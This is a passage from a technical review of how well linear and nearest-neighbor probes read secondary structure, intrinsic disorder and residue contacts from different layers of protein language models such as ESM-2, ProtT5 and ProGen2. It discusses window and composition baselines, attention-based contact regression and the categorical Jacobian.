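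The table alone is not enough to show that scores drop by the last layer, because the best of many noisy scores can never be lower than the last one, and the differences in the masked models are at most 0.006. The nearest-neighbor probe gives clearer evidence. In ESM C 300M, its three-class score fell from 0.745 at the best layer to 0.689 at the last, while the linear probe's score fell by only 0.006. A nearest-neighbor probe depends on the overall distance between hidden states, whereas a linear probe can ignore directions that don't predict the label. Secondary structure probably remains readable at the last layer but accounts for less of the distance between hidden states, because amino acid identity accounts for more.

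Larger ESM-2 models scored higher, with diminishing returns. Going from 8M to 35M, 150M and then 650M parameters, each step a little over fourfold, raised the score by 0.065, 0.046 and 0.034. Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give the probe more features and could explain part of the improvement. But hidden-state length can't explain every difference in the table. ESM C 300M matches ESM-2 650M with three-quarters as many features per residue, and ProGen2 Small scores below ESM-2 8M with more than three times as many.

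Scores for eight classes were about 0.09 to 0.13 lower than for three, but the two curves had nearly the same shape, with an average correlation of 0.996. The overall scores show no sign that finer distinctions, such as those among the three types of helix, need deeper layers. However, the rarest classes affect these scores so little that a different pattern among them could go unnoticed.

### Why ProstT5 and ProGen2 differ

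ProstT5 scores highest, but it was trained on protein structures as well as sequences. Its developers trained ProtT5 further to translate between amino acid sequences and 3Di sequences, which represent a protein's three-dimensional structure as a string of letters. The 17 million structures they used came from the AlphaFold database of predicted structures and may include some of the proteins in the probe's test data. ProstT5's score is therefore not evidence of how much structure a network can learn from amino acid sequences alone.

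It is still a useful comparison because ProstT5 and ProtT5 have the same architecture. The extra training on structure raised the three-class score by 0.034 and the eight-class score by 0.055, so most of what a linear probe can read from ProstT5 was already readable in ProtT5. ProstT5's last layer also ties for its best score. This is what one would expect if the training objective determines what the final layers preserve, because the model needs structural information through its last layer to produce 3Di letters.

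ProGen2 Medium has nearly a hundred times as many parameters as ESM-2 8M, but its best score is lower, probably mainly because its representation of each residue depends only on that residue and the ones before it. GB1's helix runs from residue 23 to residue 36, so $h_{23}$ cannot depend on any of the other 13 residues in the helix, whereas $h_{36}$ can depend on all of them. Similarly, representations in GB1's first strand cannot depend on either of the strands it pairs with, because both come later in the sequence, whereas those in its last strand can depend on both of its partners.

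If one-sided context is the cause, probes on ProGen2 should do better near the end of a helix than near its start, and better on the later strands of a sheet. Joeres and colleagues report one score for all residues, so we can't check this from their results. The training objective may also contribute. ProGen2 uses $h_{30}$ to predict residue 31, so $h_{30}$ may contain more information about residue 31 than about residue 30. ProGen2 was trained on sequences in both directions, so researchers could partly separate the two explanations by running each protein through it forwards and backwards and giving the probe both hidden states for each residue. If this nearly closed the gap to the masked models, one-sided context would be the main cause.

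### What context adds

Before the first layer of ESM-2, a residue's vector depends only on which amino acid it is. A probe at that point can do no better than assign each amino acid its most common class. A fairer baseline is a probe that reads a short window of the sequence, for example the residue itself and six neighbors on each side. For class $c$ at residue $i$, its score is

$$s_c(i) = b_c + \sum_{k=-6}^{6} w_{c,k}(x_{i+k})$$

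where $w_{c,k}(x)$ is the weight for finding amino acid $x$ at offset $k$. With three classes and 20 amino acids, this probe has 780 weights and three constants.

Qian and Sejnowski (1988), in *Predicting the Secondary Structure of Globular Proteins Using Neural Network Models*, trained a small neural network, which is more flexible than a linear probe, to predict secondary structure from windows of 13 residues. The network classified 64.3% of residues correctly in proteins unrelated to its training set.

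To compare this accuracy with the scores above, one has to convert MCC. For several classes, MCC is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{c\,s - \sum_k p_k t_k}{\sqrt{\left(s^2 - \sum_k p_k^2\right)\left(s^2 - \sum_k t_k^2\right)}}$$

where $s$ is the number of residues, $c$ the number of correct predictions, $p_k$ the number of predictions of class $k$, and $t_k$ the true number of residues in that class. If the probe predicts each class as often as it occurs, with share $q_k$, the formula reduces to a simple relation with the accuracy $a$:

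$$\text{MCC} = \frac{a - \sum_k q_k^2}{1 - \sum_k q_k^2}, \qquad a = \sum_k q_k^2 + \text{MCC}\left(1 - \sum_k q_k^2\right)$$

Suppose that 40% of residues are in helices, 25% in strands and 35% in coil. Then $\sum_k q_k^2 = 0.345$, and the best-layer scores correspond to these approximate accuracies:

| Input to the predictor | MCC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 13 residues (1988) | about 0.45 | 64% |
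| ProGen2 Small | 0.513 | 68% |
| ESM-2 8M | 0.635 | 76% |
| ESM-2 650M | 0.780 | 86% |

ESM-2 650M is about 20 percentage points more accurate than the window probe. The comparison is rough because the test proteins differ, and a window probe fitted to today's larger datasets might do better than 64%. Joeres and colleagues did not report a window baseline on their own proteins, which would have allowed a more direct comparison. ProGen2 Small is only slightly more accurate than the window probe, whose input, unlike ProGen2's, includes six residues to the right of the one being classified.

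An experiment on GB1 shows why predicting secondary structure can take more than a short window of sequence. Minor and Kim (1996), in *Context-Dependent Secondary Structure Formation of a Designed Protein Sequence*, designed an 11-amino-acid sequence and inserted it at two different places in GB1. It folded as a helix in one place and as part of the sheet in the other. A predictor that saw only those 11 residues would have to give the same answer for both.

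A single transformer layer with enough attention heads could collect everything that the window probe uses, because one head can copy information from the residue just before, another from the residue two places ahead, and so on. A respectable score in the first layers may therefore reflect only local sequence patterns. The improvement beyond that score is better evidence that the model has combined information from farther away, although it could also come from more complex use of the same neighbors.

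The result from Elnaggar and colleagues is consistent with this. Their convolutional network took the hidden states of 13 residues as input, but it scored less than two points higher than logistic regression on the hidden state of a single residue. A residue's last hidden state already contains most of what its neighbors' hidden states could add about its secondary structure.

Context also helps with the training task. Rives and colleagues compared their transformers with models that predict an amino acid from a few preceding residues. The best of these used a context size of four and had a perplexity of 17.2, compared with 8.5 for the best 34-layer transformer. Part of this difference comes from using residues on both sides of the missing residue, and part from a deep network's ability to make better use of the same residues, so it doesn't measure only the benefit of more distant context.

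### Helices and strands

Helices should be readable in earlier layers than strands. A 13-residue window centered on a helical residue includes its hydrogen-bonding partners, which are four positions away on either side. The same window can miss a strand residue's partners altogether. In GB1, for example, residue 53 contacts residue 6, but the window around residue 53 reaches back only to residue 47.

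Qian and Sejnowski's results are consistent with distant context adding more for strands than for helices. Their network, which used only a short window of sequence, had an MCC of 0.41 for helix and 0.31 for strand, although part of the difference could come from strands being rarer. Because distant context adds more for strands, strand scores should improve more in the deeper layers.

The layer-by-layer studies don't establish whether helices and strands become readable at different layers. Vig and colleagues treated helix, strand and turn-or-bend as separate categories, but they drew their conclusion about lower layers for secondary structure as a whole. Joeres and colleagues report an MCC that combines all the classes, so it could rise steadily even if helices became readable at earlier layers than strands.

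The local sequence also contains clues about strands. In GB1's last strand, TFTVT, the water-avoiding residues F and V point toward the helix and the threonines point the other way. This alternation is typical of a strand with one side against the protein's interior, and a probe could detect it from five letters. Many strands also have a partner nearby in the sequence. GB1's first two strands are next to each other in the sheet and separated by only a short turn, so a window can cover some of their paired residues.

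A good test would therefore group strands by how far away their partners are in the sequence. If deeper layers help because they bring in distant residues, the improvement in those layers should be largest for strands whose partners are all far away. If it is equally large for strands with nearby partners, deeper layers are probably making better use of local patterns.

### Early or late?

The "early" and "late" answers come from different comparisons. Vig and colleagues compared secondary structure with other properties and found that it could be read in earlier layers than binding sites and contacts. Joeres and colleagues compared layers for the same property and found that deeper ones predicted it better. Both findings would be consistent with accuracy that rises steeply over the early layers and more slowly after that.

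Probes predict secondary structure best at late layers. In ESM-2 8M and ProstT5, the last layer's score matches the best score to three decimal places. The other masked models peak before the last layer, but their last layer scores within 1% of the peak. In ProGen2 Small, the last layer reaches only 92% of the best score.

The onset layer depends on how close to the best score a probe must come. On the rough conversion above, a 13-residue window would achieve nearly 60% of ESM-2 650M's best score. A study that defined onset as half the best score could therefore place it at a layer that encodes only local patterns. A 95% threshold for ESM-2 650M is an MCC of 0.741, or about 83% accuracy, which is well above the window's score.

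ESM-2 8M has only six layers but achieves 81% of the 650M model's best score. The 650M model may reach the 81% level only after layer 6, because a deeper model can spread the same computation over more layers.

Layer-by-layer curves may also differ between model families. In *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026) applied a nearest-neighbor probe to each layer of models they had trained further on six tasks. In ESM-2, the early layers scored lower than the later ones, whereas in ESM C they did about as well as most later layers. These scores are averages over all six tasks, and for secondary structure each protein had just one label, its most common class. The results are a reason to plot ESM-2 and ESM C separately, but they don't show at which layer the secondary structure of single residues becomes readable.

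A more informative onset would start from the window baseline. With $S_{\text{window}}$ as the score of a window probe on the same proteins, the share of the additional improvement achieved by layer $l$ is

$$r_l = \frac{S_l - S_{\text{window}}}{\max_k S_k - S_{\text{window}}}$$

A value of 0 means the layer does no better than the window, and 1 means it has the best score. Plotting $r_l$ separately for helix and strand would show at which layers the probe predicts each one better than a short stretch of sequence allows.

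## At which layers can intrinsic disorder be read?

Linear probes can predict intrinsic disorder well from the last layer of a protein language model, but very few studies have compared layers. In the one detailed layer-by-layer comparison, of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, probe scores rise steeply over the first layers and peak near the middle of the network. Disorder is also harder to probe than secondary structure. Its labels are often inconsistent, and the mix of nearby amino acids already predicts it fairly well, so a good probe score may reflect little more than that mix.

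### Where the labels come from

DSSP works from the coordinates of a solved structure, so it can't supply labels for disorder. Researchers have to infer disorder from indirect evidence.

One sign of disorder is a gap in an X-ray structure. Crystallographers build the structure from a map of the electron density in a crystal. A stretch that sits differently in each copy of the protein leaves only a faint blur on the map, so its residues get no coordinates. Labels based on these gaps are binary, and they leave out proteins that are too flexible to crystallize. They also mark few residues as disordered. In CASP10, a benchmark of newly solved structures, fewer than 10% of residues were disordered (Redl, Fisicaro and colleagues, *ADOPT*, 2023). A probe fitted to such labels mostly learns to find loose ends and loops in proteins that otherwise fold.

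Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) gives a graded label for disorder. It measures chemical shifts, which depend on each atom's immediate surroundings. The CheZOD score compares a residue's measured shifts with those expected in a chain without stable structure. *SETH predicts nuances of residue disorder from protein embeddings* (Ilzhöfer, Heinzinger and Rost, 2022) uses scores from −5.6 to 16.2 and counts residues at or below 8 as disordered. Redl and colleagues add that scores below 3 indicate full disorder, while scores from 3 to 8 indicate some local structure. A linear regression trained on CheZOD scores can predict the degree of disorder. However, NMR works best on small proteins, and those in the SETH training set averaged only 113 residues.

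DisProt is a database in which curators record disordered regions from published experiments. It covers about 2,400 proteins and regions, but it doesn't include every disordered region in those proteins. A residue without a record may be ordered or unstudied. If a probe correctly predicts that an unrecorded residue is disordered, the evaluation counts the prediction as an error.

Computer predictions are the easiest disorder labels to obtain. AlphaFold2, a structure predictor, gives each residue a confidence score, pLDDT, and many studies treat residues scoring 70 or less as disordered. *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Liu, Ibarraran et al., 2026) used this threshold to collect 54 million disordered regions. But low confidence is only a rough substitute for measured disorder. Some other predictors would make the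 test circular. LoRA-DR, one of three disorder predictors used in *Evaluating transformer-based models for structural characterization of orphan proteins*, takes a language model's hidden states as its input, so a probe fitted to its output would partly be learning to reproduce the output of another probe.

Some of the disagreement between labels probably reflects real biology, because a region can be disordered alone but fold when it binds a partner. Ilzhöfer and colleagues found ten proteins that their network predicted to be ordered, although long disordered regions made up at least a third of each protein according to NMR. AlphaFold2's confidence scores mostly supported the network's predictions. In two of the ten proteins, the supposed errors overlap regions that DisProt lists as able to switch from disorder to order.

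Label quality also limits how high a probe can score. *Quality and bias of protein disorder predictors* compared 26 predictors with CheZOD scores and concluded that the quality of the training data limited their performance more than the methods did. Probe scores for disorder could therefore level off in later layers because the labels are noisy, even if those layers contain better information.

### Predicting disorder from one layer

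Two disorder predictors released in 2022, SETH and ADOPT, showed that a linear readout could match or beat much more complex predictors. For SETH, Ilzhöfer and colleagues used the last hidden states of ProtT5. For ADOPT, Redl and colleagues used ESM-1b, a 33-layer predecessor of ESM-2, and fitted a Lasso regression, a linear regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero. Both teams tested on the same 117 proteins after removing training proteins with more than about 20% sequence identity to them.

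The table gives Spearman correlations with the CheZOD scores. This measure compares the ranking of the residues and ignores the size of the errors.

| Predictor | Input for each residue | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression on ProtT5 | 1,024 numbers | 0.69 |
| Lasso regression on ESM-1b | 1,280 numbers | 0.686 |
| ODiNPred, a neural network | 157 hand-made features | 0.649 |
| Linear regression on one ProtT5 dimension | 1 number | 0.61 |
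| AlphaFold2 confidence, averaged over 5 residues | 1 number | 0.555 |

SETH is a two-layer convolutional network that takes ProtT5 embeddings as input. Its average correlation was slightly higher than the linear regression's, but the difference was not statistically significant. As with secondary structure, a linear model could already decode most of what a small network could extract.

A single dimension, number 295 of 1,024, predicted disorder almost as well as the full regression. Ilzhöfer and colleagues picked it because it had the largest weight in that regression. Its AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random ordered residue above a random disordered one, was 0.87, compared with 0.91 for the full regression. They describe this as 96% of the performance, but a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5, so a fairer figure is $(0.87 - 0.5)/(0.91 - 0.5)$, or 90% of the improvement over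 chance. Redl and colleagues got good predictions from fewer than 100 of ESM-1b's 1,280 dimensions, so the information was fairly concentrated there too.

The probes must have used information from the rest of the sequence, not just the identity of each amino acid. Redl and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each of the 20 amino acids. A probe based only on identity would give every histidine the same score, so it would show no correlation among histidines. The ESM-1b probe had a correlation of 0.643 among histidines, 0.660 among methionines, and about 0.58 even among glycines, one of its weakest cases.

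Redl and colleagues also show that assigning residues to training and test groups at random can inflate the score. The average correlation for ESM-1b was 0.745 with this random split and 0.718 when they kept all residues from each protein in the same group.

### The curve across layers

SETH and ADOPT don't compare layers, so they don't show where disorder becomes readable. Villegas García compared layers in ESM-2 3B, which has 36 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. The disorder labels for the 3,513 proteins came from MobiDB, a database that merges annotations from several sources. All the proteins had "Gold" annotations, which include manually curated records and annotations extended from those records to related proteins.

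Villegas García fitted a logistic regression to each layer's hidden states. Performance improved sharply over the first layers, then more slowly, and peaked between layers 15 and 20, roughly 40% to 55% of the way through the network.

This differs from the pattern for secondary structure, where scores in most models rose almost to the last layer. The two results are hard to compare because Joeres and colleagues did not include disorder among their 15 tasks and left out ESM-2 3B when they probed single residues. The middle peak could be a feature of this model, of the labels or of disorder itself. Disorder labels often stay the same for dozens of residues, so they might behave more like labels for whole proteins, which Joeres and colleagues usually predicted best before the deepest layers. Fitting probes for disorder and secondary structure to the same hidden states of ESM-2 3B would show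 whether the difference comes from the property being predicted.

The peak could also come from test proteins that are related to training proteins, since Villegas García describes no step to exclude them. In another experiment in the thesis, a few dimensions of ESM-2 3B were most informative around layer 24 about membership of one particular domain. If family information is generally easiest to read in the middle layers, leakage between related proteins would raise the disorder score there too.

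Other layer-by-layer studies don't show where disorder becomes readable. An abstract on the website of Mila, a Montreal AI institute, describes probes for 22 biological concepts in eight models, but doesn't give a layer for disorder. Zeisler and colleagues estimated disorder only for model-generated sequences and did not probe for it. *InterPLM* (2024) reports sparse-autoencoder features for disordered regions in ESM-2. These features show that the model represents something related to disorder, but the paper doesn't give a score for each layer. There appears to be no comparable published curve for ESM C or ProtT5.

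### An outlier dimension

Villegas García also found that one dimension of ESM-2 3B, number 1542, had an average value several orders of magnitude larger than a typical dimension's. It was an outlier at every layer, probably because each layer adds to the same residual stream. Text models also have such outlier dimensions, and removing one can damage a model's predictions far more than removing an ordinary dimension.

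To test whether the outlier was related to disorder, Villegas García fitted a separate logistic regression to each single dimension. At layer 20, number 1542 predicted disorder better than any other dimension. Its score peaked around that layer, fell, and rose again at the last one. The thesis calls the relationship a strong correlation but gives no correlation coefficient. The plotted F1 is about 0.5 at best, which is hard to judge without knowing how common disorder was in the data. If a share $p$ of residues is disordered, a probe that calls every residue disordered has

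$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This is 0.46 for $p = 0.3$ and 0.5 for $p = 1/3$. The single dimension stands out from the others, but its F1 alone is weak evidence that it identifies disorder well.

Villegas García suggests that disordered regions may act like punctuation. In text models, some dimensions take extreme values at the start of a text or at very common tokens such as a full stop, and attention concentrates on those tokens. Dimension 1542 likewise had much larger values at the start and end markers of a protein. Disordered stretches often link folded domains, so a network might use them much as a text model uses the breaks between sentences.

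The comparison to punctuation has some appeal, but the evidence for it is only correlational. If it were right, attention should concentrate on disordered residues, and removing dimension 1542 should disrupt how the model handles the domains on either side. Villegas García doesn't report testing either prediction. Disordered regions also make up a much larger share of proteins than punctuation does of text. Liu and colleagues estimate that roughly 30% of the residues in human proteins are disordered.

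The dimension might instead follow how hard a residue is to predict. *Protein language model identifies disordered, conserved motifs implicated in phase separation* found that the spread of ESM-2's probabilities over the 20 amino acids was usually small in folded regions and large in disordered ones. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that a dominant direction in the hidden states of ESM models orders proteins by how well the model can reconstruct them. A dimension that encoded uncertainty would therefore predict disorder even if the model had no separate representation of disorder.

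Conserved disordered residues could help show whether dimension 1542 tracks disorder or ESM-2's uncertainty. Most of the disordered hinge in the human protein HP1α (residues 70 to 117) is hard for ESM-2 to predict, but a short patch at residues 87 to 92 is conserved and easy to predict. The dimension's values in this patch should resemble those in the rest of the hinge if it tracks disorder, and those in HP1α's folded domains if it tracks uncertainty.

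### What amino-acid composition can explain

Liu and colleagues describe disordered regions as rich in proline and serine and poor in aliphatic and aromatic residues, which tend to avoid water. According to Piovesan's lecture slides, IUPred, a long-established disorder predictor, uses this difference by estimating from a stretch's composition how much energy it could gain from contacts between its residues.

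A composition baseline for a linear probe would count the amino acids in a window around residue $i$. With $f_a(i)$ as the share of amino acid $a$ in the window, its prediction is

$$s(i) = b + \sum_{a=1}^{20} w_a f_a(i)$$

As with the window probe for secondary structure, a transformer's first layer can collect this information. If $v_a$ is the value vector of amino acid $a$ in that layer, and a head spreads its attention evenly over the $n$ residues in the window, residue $i$ receives

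$$\sum_{j \in \text{window}} \frac{1}{n}\, v_{x_j} = \sum_{a=1}^{20} f_a(i)\, v_a$$

A linear probe can then recover the composition if the 20 vectors are distinct enough. We would therefore expect the steep rise in Villegas García's curve over the first layers if the network were only averaging over neighbors.

A simplified calculation shows how well such averaging could work. Suppose that aliphatic and aromatic residues make up one-third of folded regions and one-fifth of disordered ones, and that a probe knows only how many of them are in the window. If residues were independent and each window lay entirely in one type of region, the AUC for windows of more than a few residues would be approximately

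$$\text{AUC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{(p_f - p_d)\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{p_f(1-p_f) + p_d(1-p_d)}}\right)$$

where $p_f = 1/3$, $p_d = 1/5$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value for a single residue is exact.

| Residues in the window | AUC in the simplified case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 11 | 0.76 |
| 21 | 0.84 |
| 31 | 0.89 |
| 41 | 0.92 |

A count over 31 residues would come close to the AUC of 0.91 from linear regression on ProtT5. The count would do worse on real windows, because they cross the boundaries between regions and because folded proteins vary in composition. Using all 20 amino acids would do better than a single count. The calculation doesn't give the score on real proteins, but it shows that an AUC of around 0.9 doesn't establish that a model represents anything beyond composition.

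Published baselines only partly fill this gap. Ilzhöfer and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the identity of each single residue, and all five language models they tested beat it. That baseline ignores neighboring residues, so it cannot use composition. ODiNPred combines 157 features in a deep network, so it can use much more than composition. Its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.759 with the CheZOD scores, and 0.731 without the features that describe evolutionary history. On the 117 test proteins, its Spearman correlation was 0.037 below that of the ESM-1b probe. When Redl and colleagues obtained new predictions from ODiNPred's web server, the difference shrank to 0.015. Simpler features of the sequence may therefore provide much of the information about disorder that the probe uses.

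Each layer should be judged by how far its score exceeds that of a composition baseline fitted and tested on the same proteins as the probe, as with the window baseline for secondary structure. The composition baseline should use long windows as well as short ones, because attention can average over the whole chain.

Proteins with an ambiguous composition would be especially informative. GB1 folds stably, and 15 of its 56 residues (27%) are aliphatic or aromatic, which lies between the two shares assumed above. Under those assumptions, its composition favors "folded" over "disordered" by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. If a probe classifies many such proteins correctly, and none of their relatives were in its training data, it must be using something besides the number of aliphatic and aromatic residues. Villegas García's curve might rise above a full composition baseline in the first few layers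 or only near layer 15. To find out, one would have to fit that baseline to the same 3,513 proteins.

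## How are contacts between distant residues read from the model?

A contact involves two residues, so a probe has to combine two hidden states, as Vig and colleagues did with elementwise products. Researchers have since mostly used two other methods. One reads the attention weights, because attention already produces a number for every pair of residues. The other mutates one residue in the input and records how the model's predictions change elsewhere in the chain.

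### Attention weights as pair features

Leaving out the marking of positions and some rescaling, a head's attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q h_i) \cdot (W_K h_j) = h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's learned weights. This is a weighted sum of products of entries from the two hidden states, which is the kind of feature a contact probe needs. The difference is that the model learned these weights by predicting amino acids, without any contact labels.

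Vig and colleagues first examined each head separately. They took all pairs with an attention weight above 0.3 and calculated the share that were in contact:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \alpha_{ij} > 0.3 \text{ that are in contact}}{\text{number of pairs with } \alpha_{ij} > 0.3}$$

Only 1.3% of all residue pairs in the data were contacts. In TapeBert's best head, which is in the last of its 12 layers, contacts made up 44.7% of the pairs with attention weights above 0.3. In the best heads of four other models, also in the deepest layers, the share was 44.5% to 63.2%. These results remained significant after a correction for the number of heads tested. A network with random weights produced no attention weights above 0.3.

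Newer models have heads that match contacts even more closely. Papazoglou, Chatzigoulas and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting RNA Structure Utilizing Attention from Pretrained Language Models*, tested their method on about 15,000 proteins before applying it to RNA. In ESM-2 3B, up to 95.8% of a head's strong attention fell on contacts. They counted residues up to 9.5 ångströms apart as contacts, compared with 8 in the earlier study, which explains part of the increase.

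A head can do well on this measure and still miss most contacts, because the measure leaves out pairs the head gives little weight. Vig and colleagues therefore also fitted a probe to the weights of all the heads in a layer. In TapeBert, this attention probe found contact information mainly in the last one or two layers, whereas the probe on hidden states improved gradually over many layers. The layer where contacts appear therefore depends on whether the probe uses attention weights or hidden states.

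### A regression over all the heads

In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) combined the attention heads of all layers in one probe. Their main model, ESM-1b, has 33 layers of 20 heads, so it produces 660 attention maps per protein.

They processed each map in two steps. Contact is mutual but attention isn't, so they first made the map symmetric:

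$$M_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} + \alpha_{ji}$$

They then applied the average product correction, which subtracts the value one would expect from the overall totals of the two residues:

$$\hat M_{ij} = M_{ij} - \frac{\left(\sum_{i'} M_{i'j}\right)\left(\sum_{j'} M_{ij'}\right)}{\sum_{i'}\sum_{j'} M_{i'j'}}$$

Some residues get a lot of attention from the whole chain, so without the correction all their pairs would look like contacts. The correction removes this effect and keeps what is specific to each pair. If every entry were just the product of one number for each residue, $M_{ij} = r_i r_j$, the corrected map would be zero everywhere.

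The probe is a logistic regression on the corrected weights:

$$p(i \text{ and } j \text{ in contact}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_{k=1}^{660} \beta_k \hat M^{(k)}_{ij}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

An L1 penalty, as in the Lasso regression used for disorder, sets many of the $\beta_k$ to zero. Rao and colleagues fitted the regression on 20 proteins, and the fitted model used 102 of the 660 heads. They tested it on 14,842 proteins.

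Gremlin, the classical method used for comparison, fits a Potts model to an alignment of related sequences. For each pair of alignment columns, the model has a 20 × 20 table of couplings, which describe how strongly each amino acid at one position favors or disfavors each amino acid at the other. Gremlin takes the norm of each table and applies the same average product correction to get the contact score.

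The table gives precision for long-range contacts, meaning contacts between residues at least 24 positions apart. GB1, for example, has 528 pairs of residues that far apart, and precision at $L/2$ would cover the 28 highest-scoring pairs.

| Method | Top $L$ | Top $L/2$ | Top $L/5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on 20 proteins | 41.1% | 53.3% | 66.1% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on 1 protein | 39.2% | 50.6% | 63.0% |
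| ESM-1b, regression fitted to Gremlin's predictions | 39.9% | 51.3% | 63.0% |
| ESM-1b, plain average of 10 heads | 38.5% | 49.4% | 61.1% |
| ESM-1b, one head | 29.3% | 38.1% | 50.0% |
| Gremlin, enlarged alignments | 39.3% | 52.2% | 62.8% |
| Gremlin, alignments from ESM-1b's training data | 31.3% | 43.1% | 55.5% |
| TapeBert, regression fitted on 20 proteins | 11.2% | 14.0% | 17.9% |

The regression mostly learned which heads to use. With only 661 parameters fitted on 20 proteins, it can't have learned protein folds from its labels. Fitting it on a single protein worked nearly as well in the example shown, although the result varied considerably with the choice of protein. The regression in the third row needed no solved structures, because its labels were the $L$ pairs that Gremlin ranked highest in each of 20 alignments.

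Rao and colleagues also compared this attention probe with a bilinear probe on hidden states, which multiplies the entries of two hidden states much as attention does. The bilinear probe had a long-range precision of 20.1%, compared with 18.6% for the attention probe, but needed about 700 times as many structures for fitting. Contacts can therefore be read from hidden states too, but reading them from attention takes far fewer labels.

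Nearly half of the strong attention in TapeBert's best head fell on contacts, yet most of the regression's top predictions were wrong. The head's strong attention probably covered only a small share of the contacts in each protein.

### The categorical Jacobian

An attention probe needs at least a few labels, and it doesn't show whether the model's predictions depend on the heads it reads. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, introduced a method that needs no labels and measures the model's output directly. They called it the categorical Jacobian. For GB1 it would work like this:

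1. Run the original sequence through the model and record the output scores (logits) for all 20 amino acids at all 56 positions.
2. Replace residue 1 with each of the 20 amino acids in turn, run the model each time, and subtract the original scores from the new ones.
3. Repeat this for the other 55 positions.
4. Center the results by subtracting averages over the amino acids, and make them symmetric, so that the effect of residue 6 on residue 53 and the reverse effect count equally.
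5. For each pair of positions, reduce the 400 numbers to one by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.
6. Apply the average product correction to the resulting 56 × 56 map.

If $f(x)_{j,b}$ is the score for amino acid $b$ at position $j$, and $x^{i \to a}$ is the sequence with amino acid $a$ at position $i$, the first three steps give

$$J_{i,a,j,b} = f\left(x^{i \to a}\right)_{j,b} - f(x)_{j,b}$$

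and the fifth gives

$$C_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{20}\sum_{b=1}^{20} \tilde J_{i,a,j,b}^{\,2}}$$

where $\tilde J$ is the centered and symmetric version of $J$. For GB1, $J$ has about 1.25 million entries and takes 1,065 runs of the model, since replacing a residue with itself changes nothing.

An ordinary Jacobian uses very small changes to the input. Zhang and colleagues found that small changes barely affected ESM-2's output, and that complete substitutions gave the most accurate contact maps.

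A high value of $C_{6,53}$ means that ESM-2's predictions at one of these positions depend on which amino acid is at the other. A probe score on hidden states can't establish this dependence. But the Jacobian is computed only from the model's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't show which layers or heads produce the effect.

When the procedure is applied to a Potts model, it returns the model's own couplings, so protein language models and Potts models can be compared table by table. Zhang and colleagues calculated the classical couplings by inverting the covariance matrix of each alignment. If residue A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may vary together without touching. Inverting the matrix separates this indirect dependence from direct dependence.

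On 1,431 proteins, the average precision at $L/2$ for long-range contacts was 0.80 for the categorical Jacobian of ESM-2 3B and 0.67 for the classical couplings. It was 0.87 for ESM-2's contact head, a supervised predictor that uses the model's attention maps. These figures aren't comparable with those from ESM-1b, because contact is defined differently here, as two residues having their central carbon atoms within 10 ångströms of each other. The proteins also all came from families with more than 1,000 known sequences, where both kinds of method have plenty of data.

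The couplings themselves were also similar to the classical ones. The correlation between the two increased with the size of ESM-2 up to 150 million parameters, then leveled off.

### Folding physics or remembered motifs?

A model that predicts contacts from a single sequence might seem to have learned how proteins fold. Zhang and colleagues compared this idea with two kinds of memory:

| Hypothesis | What the weights hold | Prediction if part of a fold is missing | Context needed for one contact |
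|---|---|---|---|
| Folding physics | Rules that apply to any chain | The rest may unfold or fold differently | Possibly the whole chain |
| Family memory | A coupling model for each family | The rest keeps its usual fold | Enough to recognize the family |
| Motif memory | Couplings between pairs of short segments | The rest keeps its usual fold | The two segments and their surroundings |

ESM-2 has been found to be more accurate for proteins with many relatives in its training data. This is part of the evidence against the idea that it predicts contacts using physical rules, which should work equally well for a protein without relatives.

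They also tested 18 isoforms, variants of a protein made from the same gene, that lack part of a structured domain. One isoform of human myoglobin, for example, lacks two of the protein's helices. ESMFold, which predicts structures from ESM-2's hidden states, predicted almost the same shape for the remaining part as in the complete protein, with an average deviation of 0.81 ångströms. That shape is physically unlikely because it would expose water-avoiding residues that the missing helices cover in the complete protein.

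This is suggestive, but nobody had measured the structures of these isoforms. The error could also come from the large component of ESMFold that was trained on solved structures. AlphaFold2, which takes alignments as input, made the same error.

To distinguish the two kinds of memory, Zhang and colleagues masked all of a protein except two 11-residue segments that touch in the folded structure. They then gradually unmasked residues on the outer side of each segment and used the contact head to see when the predicted contact returned. They counted the contact as restored when a score based on the original contact probabilities rose above 0.5.

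| Distance between segment centers | Segment pairs | Residues unmasked next to each segment when half the pairs had recovered | Share of recoveries with a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 residues | 4,022 | about 16 | 82% |
| 50 to 100 residues | 1,273 | 22 | 76% |
| More than 100 residues | 304 | 30 | 64% |

A "sudden jump" means that one additional residue raised the recovery score by more than 0.5. In SusD, a starch-binding protein, two helices are centered on residues 225 and 421. ESM-2 didn't predict their contact at all with 13 extra residues next to each segment, but recovered it completely with 14, even though only 50 residues of the protein were visible.

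Unmasking neighboring residues was about 2.5 to 3 times as effective as unmasking the same number at random. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ESM-2 stores statistics about pairs of interacting motifs and retrieves those statistics when it detects both motifs, and that it hasn't learned the physics of folding.

The experiment shows that ESM-2 can predict many contacts from only part of a protein's sequence. It is less clear that the model recognizes motifs rather than families. When half the pairs had recovered, between 54 and 82 residues were visible, and a complete domain can be that short (GB1 has 56 residues). A stretch of that length could be enough to identify a family, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule this out. The random control doesn't settle the question, because scattered residues may also make a family harder to recognize. A better control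 would unmask a continuous stretch of the same length elsewhere in the protein. If that restored the contact equally well, memory of the family would be the better explanation.

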